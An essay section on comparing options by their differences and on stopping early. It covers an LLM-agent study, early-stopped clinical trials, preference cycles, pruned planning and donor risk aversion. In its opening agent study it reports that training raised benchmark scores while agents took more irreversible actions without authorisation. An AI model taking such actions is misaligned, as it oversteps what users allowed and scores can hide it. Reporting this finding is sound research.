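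Language-model agents now make similar choices when they use software on someone's behalf. An agent asked to send a payment can confirm the amount with the user, look it up or send the money immediately. *When2Call*, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models choose correctly between using a tool, asking a question, answering directly and saying they can't help.

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) saved 1,036 decision points from simulated tasks and copied each one for every action the agent could take. The options were to ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. In each copy, the agent took one of these actions for a single turn, then finished the task in its usual way. The researchers scored each of the 3,115 results by adding credit for success and subtracting penalties for interaction and for critical errors, meaning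 irreversible actions taken without the required authorisation.

Of the 18 decision rules compared on these records, always making an irreversible change when possible did worst, scoring 0.21 below the best fixed choice. Always asking the user was second worst, at 0.16 below, while always searching was only 0.007 below. Checking by looking something up often loses little, but asking about everything can do nearly as much harm as acting too soon.

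Liu and colleagues then trained a small model, SURE-Act, to choose between actions for a larger one. Training it to predict differences between actions, as well as each action's result, raised its average score by 0.031. Starting both actions from the same saved state makes their results easier to compare, but the results were still noisy. When the researchers repeated the process three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

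Training on differences is also risky when harms are rare. Liu and colleagues prove that their method of learning from differences can favour the action that wins more often over the one that is better on average. The water company would make the same mistake if it chose the chemical because it usually turns out better. The records contain only one result per action, so most of them would not show a rare harm.

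SURE-Act also needed a rule for when to stop intervening. When it chose the type of action throughout a task, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, and the agent's overall task score fell by 0.071. Liu and colleagues then made it hand back control after proposing the same type of action three times in a row. With this rule, it overrode the agent at 23% of decision points, and the score rose by 0.034 compared with the agent working alone.

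On unfamiliar tasks, three sizes of agent improved by an average of 0.022 to 0.058, although two of the three gains could be due to the particular tasks in the test. But critical errors became more common in every test for which the researchers reported them separately. The benchmark's overall score and the score used in training are different measures, so an agent can improve on the benchmark while taking more irreversible actions without permission. The training records also show the effect of only one intervention at a time, so they may miss errors that result from several in a row.

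## Clinical trials stopped early

Liu and colleagues could copy a saved state and try a different action in each copy, but doctors can't give the same patient two treatments and see which works better. They instead run randomised trials, which assign patients to two groups by chance. Age, diet and anything else that affects both groups alike should then roughly cancel when researchers subtract one group's results from the other's. Most trials compare the groups on one main outcome, such as heart attacks, and some end early once that difference is clear. The trials that end early are real examples of difference evaluation with early stopping, and there have been enough of them for researchers to measure how inaccurate their results are.

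### Wald's test

The encyclopedia entry *Sequential Analysis* traces the idea to 1929, when Dodge and Romig designed inspections for batches of goods. Inspectors took a second sample only if the first was inconclusive. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) developed a general method that allows testing to stop after any observation.

Suppose doctors treat patients in pairs, giving one patient treatment A and the other treatment B, and ignore any pair in which both do equally well. They want to know whether A does better in 60% of the remaining pairs or B does. Wald's sequential probability ratio test works like this:

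1. Start the score at 0.
2. When A does better, add ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. When B does better, subtract the same amount.
3. If the score reaches +2.94, stop and choose A. If it reaches −2.94, stop and choose B.
4. Otherwise, treat another pair.

The score is the log likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the results are if A is better than if B is. For an error rate of 5% in each direction, the limits are

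±ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ±ln 19 ≈ ±2.94

so the doctors stop when the results are at least 19 times as probable on one hypothesis as on the other. Here that means a lead of eight pairs, because a lead of seven gives a score of only 2.84.

Later pairs could still reverse the lead, so this isn't sound stopping. But as Wald (1945) notes in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, the investigator can decide beforehand what risk of a wrong choice to accept. In this example the risk is just under 4%, and the doctors need about 37 pairs on average, compared with about 75 in a fixed-size trial with the same error rate. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, assuming that one of the two hypotheses is true. If the treatments are equally good, the doctors need 64 pairs on average and still end up choosing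 one treatment over the other.

In most modern trials, a committee looks at the results a few times instead of after every patient. Each look is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. If two treatments are equally good and the committee uses the usual 5% threshold, five evenly spaced looks will give a false alarm about 14% of the time. Committees therefore tend to demand stronger evidence early in a trial. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, if the committee looks once before the end, at the halfway point, the difference at that look must be at least 2.78 times its standard error, compared with the usual 1.96.

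### Why the winner looks too good

A stopping rule can keep the risk of a wrong choice low and still exaggerate how much better the winner is. If the doctors stop when A leads by eight pairs, the length of the trial determines A's record:

| Pairs when the trial stops | Pairs in which A did better | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 80 | 44 | 55% |

If A really does better in 60% of pairs, its observed share of wins is too high in any trial that chooses it before 40 pairs, and most trials stop before then. Among trials that choose A, that share averages about 66%. Shin and colleagues described the same upward bias in averages from any process that stops after a good result.

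The bias is worse when a trial stops after few events (occurrences of the main outcome, such as heart attacks or deaths). *When (Not) to Stop a Clinical Trial for Benefit* (Pocock, 2005) gives the example of a trial with 66 events. For a difference to be significant at about the 0.1% level, the events have to split roughly 46 to 20 between the control and treatment groups, a 57% reduction in risk. A trial that stops at that threshold will show an effect at least that large, even if the real effect is modest.

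Pocock chose 66 because it was the median in a review by Montori, Devereaux and colleagues (2005), *Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*. They found 143 such trials, which had enrolled an average of 63% of their planned patients. The median reported relative risk (the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group) was 0.53, a reduction of nearly half. No trial with more than 195 events had a reported relative risk below 0.50.

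Only 14 of the 143 reports adjusted their results for early stopping. In one that didn't, 1 of 184 patients who took warfarin for longer after a hip replacement had a complication from blood clots, compared with 9 of 176 who took it briefly, a relative risk of 0.11. Montori and colleagues adjusted the relative risk to 0.29, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 2.3. The adjusted result is compatible with either a large benefit or harm.

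### How large is the exaggeration?

Large effects could also mean that committees stop trials of unusually good treatments. To check, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 stopped trials with 424 others that had asked the same 63 questions and had not stopped early. The reviewers who matched the trials didn't know their results. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others:

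| Events in the stopped trial | Ratio of relative risks | What it would report if other trials found a 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 | 70% |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 | 48% |
| More than 500 | 0.88 | 30% |
| All trials | 0.71 | 43% |

Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference once Bassler and colleagues took the number of events into account. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials combined showed no significant benefit.

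Several statisticians thought the comparison was unfair. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, likened it to moving patients who do well into the treatment group after the trial and then finding that the treatment works. In a letter published alongside theirs, Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that an average of all the trials is essentially unbiased, and that leaving out those stopped early would bias it.

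Suppose a drug cuts risk by 20%, and four trials planned to be the same size find reductions of 5%, 15%, 25% and 35% at the halfway point. The trial that found 35% stops early. The other three continue, find a 20% reduction in their second halves, and finish with an average reduction of 17.5%. The stopped trial's estimate is 15 percentage points too high, but comparing it with the average of the other three suggests it is 17.5 points too high. Averaging all four trials, weighted by their number of patients, gives exactly 20%.

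The critics were therefore right that 0.71 overstates the problem. Bassler and colleagues replied that they had also compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, and still found a ratio of 0.85. They thought 0.85 might understate the problem, because stopped trials carry more weight in real averages than theory predicts, possibly because an apparent success discourages further trials. The real ratio is probably between 0.71 and 0.85.

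Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, avoided the dispute by simulating a million trials in which they knew each treatment's true effect. About 47,000 trials crossed the O'Brien–Fleming limit halfway through. Their median reported reduction in risk was 55%, while the median true reduction was 39%. Stricter limits reduced the exaggeration only a little. Having more events reduced it a lot, and with about 250 events the typical exaggeration was below five percentage points, whether or not the trial had stopped early. These results depend on expert guesses about how often new treatments work, and the exaggeration was larger under more pessimistic guesses.

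In fewer than 1% of the stopped trials, the chosen treatment made the main outcome worse. An agent that needs only the sign of the difference in the main outcome would therefore nearly always be right. But the sign of the total difference also depends on side effects. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 untreated patients have a heart attack, and a drug causes 9 equally serious harms per 1,000. If the drug reduces heart attacks by 55%, it prevents 11 and seems better by 2, but if the reduction is 39%, it prevents about 8 and is worse by 1.

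### Harms that need more time

Early stopping also leaves researchers with less information about side effects. Suppose 500 patients take a drug that harms 1 in 1,000 patients per year, and that this harm almost never occurs otherwise. Researchers should expect two cases in four years but only one in two years. The chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − e⁻², or 86%, in the four-year trial and 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, in the two-year trial.

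| | Four years | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cases | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one case | 86% | 63% |
| Chance of at least three cases | 32% | 8% |
| Chance of at least one case, if the harm begins only after two years | 63% | 0% |

The third row may matter more than the second, because one case might look like bad luck. Halving the follow-up cuts the chance of seeing three cases to a quarter of what it was and hides a delayed harm completely.

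The JUPITER trial illustrates the problem with a more common side effect. Ridker, Danielson and colleagues (2008), in *Rosuvastatin to Prevent Vascular Events in Men and Women*, gave either a cholesterol-lowering drug or a placebo to 17,802 apparently healthy people who had normal cholesterol but signs of inflammation. They planned to continue until 520 people had had a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke. The difference crossed the limit at the first planned check of the drug's benefit, and the trial ended after a median of 1.9 years:

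| | Drug | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major cardiovascular events | 142 | 251 | −109 |
| Deaths from any cause | 198 | 247 | −49 |
| New diabetes reported by doctors | 270 | 216 | +54 |

The diabetes figures are less reliable than the others because the committee that confirmed cardiovascular events didn't review them. Fasting blood sugar was also the same in both groups. Ridker and colleagues said the increase could be due to chance. But NEJM Clinician later noted that several trials and combined analyses had also suggested that this class of drugs raises the risk of diabetes.

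The difference in diabetes was about 2.4 times its standard error. If the trial had been half as long and the rates had stayed the same, there would have been 135 cases against 108, a difference of about 1.7 standard errors. Many researchers would then have reported no significant difference. The benefit was 5.5 standard errors, so it would have passed the usual threshold at either length.

If the benefit was also exaggerated, the balance between benefit and harm changes considerably. At face value, the drug prevented two cardiovascular events for every extra case of diabetes. Ridker and colleagues observed a 44% reduction in cardiovascular events, but earlier trials of similar drugs would have predicted about 25%. A 25% reduction would have prevented about 63 events, little more than the 54 extra cases of diabetes. The drug might still be worth taking, since a heart attack is usually worse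 than a diagnosis of diabetes, and fewer people died in the group that took it. But people may take such drugs for decades, and fewer than 700 people in each group were followed for at least four years.

### Putting harms in the stopping rule

A sequential test can detect harm as well as benefit. The encyclopedia article *Sequential probability ratio test* describes research by Spiegelhalter and colleagues showing that Wald's test could have helped identify Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered his patients, much earlier.

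*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) describes the Women's Health Initiative's trial of hormone treatment after menopause, which gave 8,506 women hormones and 8,102 a placebo. The researchers hoped the hormones would prevent heart disease, but their rules for stopping the trial also set limits for breast cancer, stroke, blood clots in the lungs and other outcomes. Stopping for breast cancer required less evidence than stopping for a benefit. A "global index" counted each woman's first serious event, from a list of seven diseases plus death from other causes.

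The trial was due to last about 8.5 years. At the tenth check, after an average of 5.2 years, breast cancer had crossed its limit and the global index also pointed towards harm, so the monitoring board recommended stopping. For every 10,000 women taking hormones for a year, the results were:

| Outcome | Difference in cases |
|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | +7 |
| Stroke | +8 |
| Blood clot in the lungs | +8 |
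| Breast cancer | +8 |
| Colorectal cancer | −6 |
| Hip fracture | −5 |
| Global index | +19 |

A trial that had looked only at fractures would have favoured the hormones. One that had looked at breast cancer but stopped after three years would have missed the harm:

| Breast cancers by the end of | Hormones | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 37 | 47 |
| Year 3 | 65 | 70 |
| Year 4 | 105 | 92 |
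| Year 5 | 139 | 104 |

Some harms appeared early. In the first year, 43 women taking hormones developed coronary heart disease, compared with 23 taking the placebo. The board noticed the cardiovascular harms in 1999 and had the researchers tell participants about them, but let the trial continue because the overall balance of harms and benefits was still unclear. Some benefits were also slow to appear, and the reduction in colorectal cancer began only in the third year.

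The global index is a rough evaluation of whole outcomes, and as with other such evaluations, it is hard to decide what to count. The index gives a hip fracture the same weight as a stroke and leaves out dementia, which a companion study in 2003 found to be more common among older women taking the hormones. Stopping a trial early can also exaggerate the harm or benefit that led to the decision. After the investigators adjusted for their repeated checks, the confidence interval for breast cancer ran from a 17% reduction in risk to a 92% increase.

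### Who pays for more evidence

Whether to continue a trial depends on the value of computation, except that much of the burden falls on patients. In their reply to Bassler and colleagues, Korn, Freidlin and Mooney point to a trial that added chemotherapy to radiotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus. Researchers stopped assigning patients after 90 had joined. Three years after treatment, 30% of those who received both treatments were alive, and none of those who received radiotherapy alone were. More patients would have given a better estimate of the benefit, but half of them would have received radiotherapy alone.

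Bassler and colleagues answer that committees also have a duty to future patients, who may number hundreds of thousands and need accurate information about risks as well as benefits. Pocock gives an example in which waiting helped. In the CHARM trials of a heart failure drug, 260 patients taking the drug had died after about a year, compared with 339 taking a placebo. This 24% reduction crossed the stopping limit, but the committee let the trials continue. By the planned end, 886 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 945 taking the placebo, a reduction of only 9%.

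The committee didn't know that the effect would shrink. If the 24% reduction had been real and had lasted, continuing the trial would have led to roughly 150 avoidable deaths in the placebo group. That is a lot to risk for a better estimate, even one that would guide the treatment of many more people.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accept that trials stopped early tend to exaggerate treatment effects, but would adjust the estimates rather than avoid early stopping. They would stop a trial if the treatment clearly saves lives. If long-term safety matters and waiting is unlikely to cause participants serious harm, they would require very strong evidence to stop early for benefit, or rule it out. This seems right, but adjusting the estimate doesn't recover the missing data on side effects. Researchers can keep following patients after a trial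 stops, as they did in about half of the trials that ended recruitment early in Montori and colleagues' review. But if the placebo group starts taking the drug, there is no longer an untreated group for comparison.

### Simulated patients

An agent that simulates the consequences of its actions can make the same mistakes. If it stops as soon as one action is clearly ahead on its main goal, it may miss harms that take longer to appear. It will also tend to overestimate the lead. The overestimate doesn't matter if the agent only needs to know which action did better on that goal, but it can mislead the agent when it subtracts the harm from side effects or compares the leading action with a third option. The agent can avoid this by running new simulations after it stops and using only those to estimate the lead. In medicine, that would mean recruiting patients for another trial.

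The ethical case for stopping early mostly disappears in a simulation, because no one receives the worse treatment. Delay can still do harm if someone is waiting for the decision, but otherwise more simulation takes only time and computing power. The agent can also run both actions from the same starting point with the same chance events, and it can simulate ten years without waiting ten years.

However, a trial can reveal a harm that nobody predicted, because patients' bodies respond whether or not researchers understand why, while a simulation can only produce harms that its model allows for. If the model had no link between hormones and breast cancer, the agent could simulate a million women for fifty years and find no difference in breast cancer between the groups.

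## People who compare features and drop branches

Unlike chess programs, people choosing a flat or a job seldom follow a written rule, and they often can't say afterwards how they compared their options. Psychologists have to infer the method from people's choices, or from the order in which they look at the facts. Their results suggest that people often compare options feature by feature and leave some futures unexamined, sometimes in ways that conflict with what they say they want.

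### Weighing each difference

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a form of difference evaluation that he called the additive difference model. A person compares two options on one feature at a time, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. The person prefers x to y when

Σ φᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) > 0

Here uᵢ(x) is the value of x on feature i, and φᵢ is a function that determines how much a difference in value influences the choice. A larger advantage always has more influence, and an advantage for x has the same influence as an equal advantage for y.

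Tversky thought that people would often find comparing options feature by feature easier than working out a total for each. Comparing two job candidates' intelligence is simpler than judging the combined effect of one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability, which have no common unit. Comparing by feature also makes it obvious when one option is slightly better on every feature, which two separate totals may hide.

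Comparing weighted differences always agrees with comparing totals if every weighting function is linear, so that doubling a difference doubles its influence. Otherwise the person's choices may not be transitive, meaning that they may prefer x to y and y to z but not x to z. Tversky proved that when options differ on three or more features, the additive difference model guarantees transitive choices only if all the weighting functions are linear. With two features, choices are still transitive under curved functions if both features use the same curve, apart from a change of units.

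The trouble arises because differences add up across comparisons, but weighted differences may not. Suppose x is 2 points better than y on some feature, and y is 2 points better than z, so x is 4 points better than z. If the person squares each difference, the two smaller steps count for 4 + 4 = 8, while the direct comparison counts for 16.

For example, suppose a tenant scores three flats like this:

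| | Location | Size | Light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 7 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| Flat B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Flat C | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |

The tenant compares two flats at a time, squaring each difference but keeping its sign:

| Comparison | Differences | Plain sum | Weighted sum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | +3, +2, −4 | +1 | 9 + 4 − 16 = −3 | B |
| B − C | +2, −4, +2 | 0 | 4 − 16 + 4 = −8 | C |
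| C − A | −5, +2, +2 | −1 | −25 + 4 + 4 = −17 | A |

The tenant prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. If the tenant would pay £10 for each swap, someone could lead them from A to B to C and back to A, leaving them £30 poorer. The tenant hasn't ignored any feature or stopped early, so the cycle is due only to the non-linear weighting. The theorem guarantees only that such a cycle exists somewhere among the possible options, so a tenant with a smaller choice of flats might never encounter one.

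Ignoring small differences is an extreme kind of non-linear weighting. Tversky imagines someone who plans to buy the simplest model of a car for $2,089. Paying $78 more for power steering seems negligible next to the price of the car, as does paying $47 for a radio or $64 for power brakes. The buyer keeps adding extras until the car costs $2,593, and then realises that together they aren't worth the additional $504.

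Side effects can build up in the same way. A factory owner who ignores any pollution increase below 5% could approve ten changes that each add 4% and end up with 48% more pollution. The same owner might have rejected a single change that added 48%.

### Tversky's gambles

To find out whether people really choose in cycles, Tversky offered students these gambles, two at a time:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
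|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to see. Tversky expected some students to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the list and the better odds when they were far apart.

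Eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session. Over the next five weeks, each of the eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight violated transitivity, five of them to a statistically significant degree.

Each choice of the larger prize cost the students between 6 and 12 cents in average winnings. As with the car, these losses each looked negligible but added up. The four steps from e to a cost 37 cents in total, and the students noticed that difference when they compared a with e directly.

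The pattern depended heavily on the gambles. When Tversky tested 36 other students, 13 met the same criterion with these gambles, but only six did when the steps in probability were twice as large.

According to *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (2020), early replications supported Tversky's finding of preference cycles, but more recent research has cast doubt on the evidence from his gambles. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered his data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was still lacking.

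One difficulty is that people may change their minds between choices. Suppose someone's ranking of three gambles, from best to worst, is a-b-c, b-c-a or c-a-b, each a third of the time. Each ranking is consistent, but over many choices this person picks a over b two-thirds of the time, and likewise b over c and c over a.

A stricter test allows for people changing their rankings between choices. The student described above usually chose a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e and e over a. A consistent ranking can include at most four of those five preferences, so the five frequencies should add up to at most 4, however often the student changed rankings. They add up to 4.10, but with 20 choices per pair, that is only about half a standard error above the limit. This student may therefore have switched between consistent rankings instead of having intransitive preferences.

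If the cycles were real, they were mistakes by the students' own standards, because most said that preferences should be transitive. Some found it hard to believe that theirs had not been. Tversky nonetheless doubted that the students were irrational, because a shortcut that occasionally produces a cycle may still be worth using if it saves enough effort. But such shortcuts are less reliable when someone has arranged the options to exploit them, as Tversky had and as a car dealer may do by offering extras one by one.

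### Cancelling features

Tversky also described a shortcut in which people cancel differences that are about equal. Someone choosing between two houses might decide that the better style of one makes up for the better location of the other. They then only have to decide whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

This is riskier than cancelling a shared effect, because style and location cancel only if the buyer has judged both correctly. If location is really worth $10,000 more than style, the comparison is off by $10,000.

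Even when cancelling gives the right choice, it could affect how the buyer feels about it. Suppose a buyer compares two houses on a good street, then two on a bad one:

| | Features both houses share | Unique features of the better house | Unique features of the other house | Total for the better house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good street | +80 | −10 | −15 | +70 |
| Bad street | −60 | +20 | +15 | −40 |

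On each street, the buyer can ignore the shared features and correctly choose the house that is better by 5. But a buyer who then judges the chosen house by its unique features alone will be disappointed with the one on the good street, worth +70, and pleased with the one on the bad street, worth −40. That buyer might keep searching on the good street and stop on the bad one. The lead in the water company's pipe caused a similar problem, since comparing the two methods gave no reason to look for a third.

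### Does the order of looking matter?

In *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice*, Reeck, Wall and Johnson (2017) recorded how 193 people gathered information before choosing between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, such as $42.40 today or $48.80 in four weeks. The screen hid each amount and each date until the participant moved the mouse over it. Some participants mostly compared amount with amount and date with date, which the researchers called comparative search. Others mostly looked at the amount and date of one option before moving to the other, which they called integrative search. Comparative searchers were about 60% more likely to choose the larger, later payment.

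Patient people might simply prefer to search that way. To test whether the search itself affected the choice, Reeck and colleagues ran a second experiment with 207 people. For half of them, information took an extra second to appear whenever they moved between the amount and date of the same option. For the others, the delay came when they moved between options. Participants mostly switched to the faster kind of search, and only six correctly guessed what the researchers had changed.

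The people steered towards comparative search made more patient choices. Reeck and colleagues estimated that this group would have wanted $820 today in place of $1,000 in a month, while those steered towards integrative search would have accepted $725. This may be because comparing the amounts draws attention to what a person gives up by taking the money early.

Comparative search also seemed to make people more sensitive to the baseline. In the first experiment, participants were more patient when the later payment was the default, but this effect was clear only among comparative searchers. In the second experiment, the difference between the two groups appeared only when the researchers excluded trials in which people had avoided the delay. This evidence is weaker because people who avoided the delay may have differed from those who didn't.

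The main result may not be reliable either. An entry in FORRT's database of replications, *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice*, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which failed. The attempt was part of *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), which repeated 26 online experiments and found a significant result in the original direction in 14. The repeat of Reeck and colleagues' experiment had 1,044 participants, about five times as many as the original. The project chose its sample sizes to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as large as the original. A failed replication doesn't prove that search has no effect, but any effect is probably smaller than the original difference between $820 and $725.

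There is also evidence that comparative search doesn't always go with patience. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2018), in *Temporal Discounting and Search Habits*, tracked the eye movements of 27 people choosing between pairs of payments. For example:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | $30 | $40 | −$10 |
| Later | $30 | $10 | +$20 |
| Total | $60 | $50 | +$10 |

In this layout, people who looked across options tended to be less patient than those who looked at both payments within an option. The first group's choices depended mostly on the difference between the sooner payments, while the second group was more sensitive to the totals.

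This was only a correlation in a small group, and how participants searched on a trial didn't predict what they chose on it. Still, it suggests that comparing features doesn't by itself make people patient or impatient. It may give more influence to whichever difference the layout makes easy to see, which was the amount of money in one experiment and tomorrow's payment in the other. Someone who added both differences in the table would find that option 1 pays $10 more overall.

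Neither answer is clearly a mistake, because people can reasonably disagree about how much a month's wait matters. But if a one-second delay changed someone's price by $95, most people would probably not consider the delay a good reason for the change. They would also be unlikely to notice its influence, since participants generally reported that the delay hadn't affected how they did the task.

### Giving up after a large loss

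Choices between payments involve only a few facts, but people planning several steps ahead also have to decide which futures to explore. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested this with a game played on six boxes. From each box, a player could move to either of two others, and each move won or lost a fixed amount of money. The 46 volunteers first practised until they could find their way around, then planned sequences of two to eight moves to earn as much as possible. With eight moves, there were 256 possible sequences.

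Most moves won or lost 20 pence, but one kind won 140 and another caused a large loss. The large loss was 140, 100 or 70 pence, depending on the volunteer's group. From one of the boxes, a player with three moves could go through the large loss, lose another 20 and then win 140, or take a safer route:

| Size of the large loss | Route through the loss | Best route avoiding it | Cost of avoiding it |
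|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 100 | +20 | −20 | 40 |
| 70 | +50 | −20 | 70 |

Stopping at a loss of 140 is sound here if the player knows the map, because the two remaining moves can win at most 120 and the route's total can't exceed −20. But if the loss is only 70, stopping is unsound, because the same two moves would bring the total to +50.

Volunteers in the 70-pence group usually took the loss and collected the reward when they had only three moves to plan. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the reward.

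Huys and colleagues compared several models of how the volunteers might have planned. A model in which volunteers examined every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their choices. The best model, which predicted 91%, included a general chance that they would stop examining a sequence after any move and a separate chance that they would stop after a large loss, with everything beyond that point treated as worth nothing. It also included an attraction to boxes that had often led to rewards. The estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves for 40 of the 46 volunteers.

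To see how this changes a choice, suppose a player has a 50% chance of stopping after a large loss and a 10% chance of stopping after any other move. With a loss of 100, the three-move route through the loss appears to be worth

−100 + 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 0.9 × 140 = −47

The safer route loses 20, wins 20 and loses 20, so it appears to be worth

−20 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.9² × (−20) = −18.2

The player therefore avoids the loss, although going through it would earn 40 more. With a loss of 70, the route through it appears to be worth −17, so the player still takes it, as the volunteers usually did. In longer problems, the chances of stopping compound, so later rewards have less influence.

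Feeling losses more strongly than equal gains does not seem to fully explain why people avoid these routes. Huys and colleagues found that a special tendency to stop after losses improved their model's predictions even when the model allowed for this difference in feeling. The volunteers treated large losses as only about 1.4 times as important as gains of the same size. For a route that loses 20, loses 100 and then wins 140 to seem as bad as it would if the player never saw the final win, the loss of 100 would have to feel like a loss of 240.

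### Pruning without a special rule

Chen, Jensen and Mattar (2024), in *Some and Done?*, showed that similar behaviour can arise without any rule for stopping at losses. Their simulated agent looks past a loss but isn't sure that it can reach the reward on the other side. Suppose an action loses 10 at once and leads to a reward of 15 if the agent then makes three moves correctly, while the alternative is worth 0. If the agent thinks each move has a 10% chance of going wrong, the action appears to be worth

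−10 + 0.9³ × 15 = +0.9

so the agent takes it. If the agent thinks the chance is 20%, the action appears to be worth −2.3, and the agent avoids it. If its moves would in fact never go wrong, it has given up a gain of 5.

This is plausible for the six-box game, because volunteers could start playing once they reached the target in nine out of ten practice trials, so they could still have been unsure of the map. But this doubt makes all distant outcomes count for less, whether they follow a loss or a gain. Chen and colleagues accept that their model doesn't explain why people stopped more often after large losses in particular. They suggest that greater uncertainty about more distant moves might explain it, but it isn't clear why people would be less certain after a loss than after a gain at the same distance.

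Whether pruning after losses is a mistake depends on how well people adjust it. Ignoring everything beyond a large loss can nearly halve the work in a three-move problem, which may be worth losing a little money. In that case, people should prune less when it loses them more money. Huys and colleagues found no such adjustment. The volunteers were about as likely to stop after a loss of 70, where stopping could reduce their winnings, as after a loss of 140, where it did not. Part of their pay depended on their winnings, so this looks like a mistake by their own standards. However, each group had only 15 or 16 people, and the analysis covered 24 problems per person, so the study could have missed a modest adjustment.

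People prune unevenly when they examine an action with an early loss less than one whose losses come later. A patient might reject an operation because the recovery is painful, without thinking about the healthy years afterwards, but look much further ahead when considering tablets. The patient could then overlook a good option, although the comparison would still include the pain.

A late harm is easier to miss. Chen and colleagues also simulated an action that gains 10 at once but leads to an unavoidable loss of 15. With three moves in between, an agent that thinks it has a 20% chance of escaping the loss at each move would value the action at

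10 − 0.8³ × 15 = +2.3

and choose it over an alternative worth 0, although the action really loses 5.

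## Donors: risk in the difference made, infinite totals and unknown effects

Unlike the people in these experiments, who chose for themselves, donors choose on behalf of others, and they often say that they want to make a difference. Taken literally, this means comparing the world with the gift to a baseline, the world without it. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues argue in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022) that this comparison is harmless for a donor who averages the possible differences but can go wrong for one who dislikes risk.

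### The gift that looks safe

Suppose the world will be worth 100 if a harvest succeeds and 0 if it fails, with equal chances. Gift X is food aid that adds 10, but only if the harvest fails. Gift Y adds 4.5 either way. A common way to model risk aversion is to take the square root of each result before averaging, so that a sure amount counts for more than a gamble with the same average. The donor could apply the square root to the value of the whole world or only to the difference the gift makes:

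| | Harvest succeeds | Harvest fails | Average | Average root of the world's value | Average root of the difference made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 100 | 0 | 50 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Gift X | 100 | 10 | 55 | 6.58 | 1.58 |
| Gift Y | 104.5 | 4.5 | 54.5 | 6.17 | 2.12 |

A donor who is risk averse about the state of the world prefers X, which works like insurance, while one who is risk averse about their own contribution prefers Y, because X has a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Yet Y leaves things slightly worse on average and more uncertain, since the world's value could range from 4.5 to 104.5 instead of from 10 to 100. Without the square root, X leads by 0.5 whether the donor compares totals or differences.

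Greaves and colleagues call the second donor's attitude difference-making risk aversion, and think it helps to explain why people split their donations. Suppose $1,000 does 10 units of good at a malaria charity and 9 at a deworming charity, but each charity has an independent 50% chance of achieving nothing. Giving everything to the malaria charity does 5 units of good on average, and splitting the money equally does 4.75. But splitting halves the chance of achieving nothing, and raises the average square root of the good done from 1.58 to 1.86. Donors with this attitude also tend to favour health programmes over efforts to prevent human extinction, even if they agree that those efforts do more good on average, because a single gift will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

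### Worse for the world

This caution can lead a donor to choose what is plainly the worse gamble for the world. Greaves and colleagues give an example that depends on a coin toss, here with one of the prizes set at 25:

| | World if heads | World if tails | Difference if heads | Difference if tails | Average root of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 10 | 0 | | | |
| Gift A | 20 | 10 | +10 | +10 | 3.16 |
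| Gift B | 10 | 25 | 0 | +25 | 2.50 |

Either gift leaves a 50% chance of a world worth 10. Otherwise the world is worth 20 with A and 25 with B. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should therefore choose B. In the language of decision theory, B stochastically dominates A, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. The cautious donor chooses A anyway, and would do so until B's better result reached 40. (The paper's own cut-off, 22.5, appears to be a slip.)

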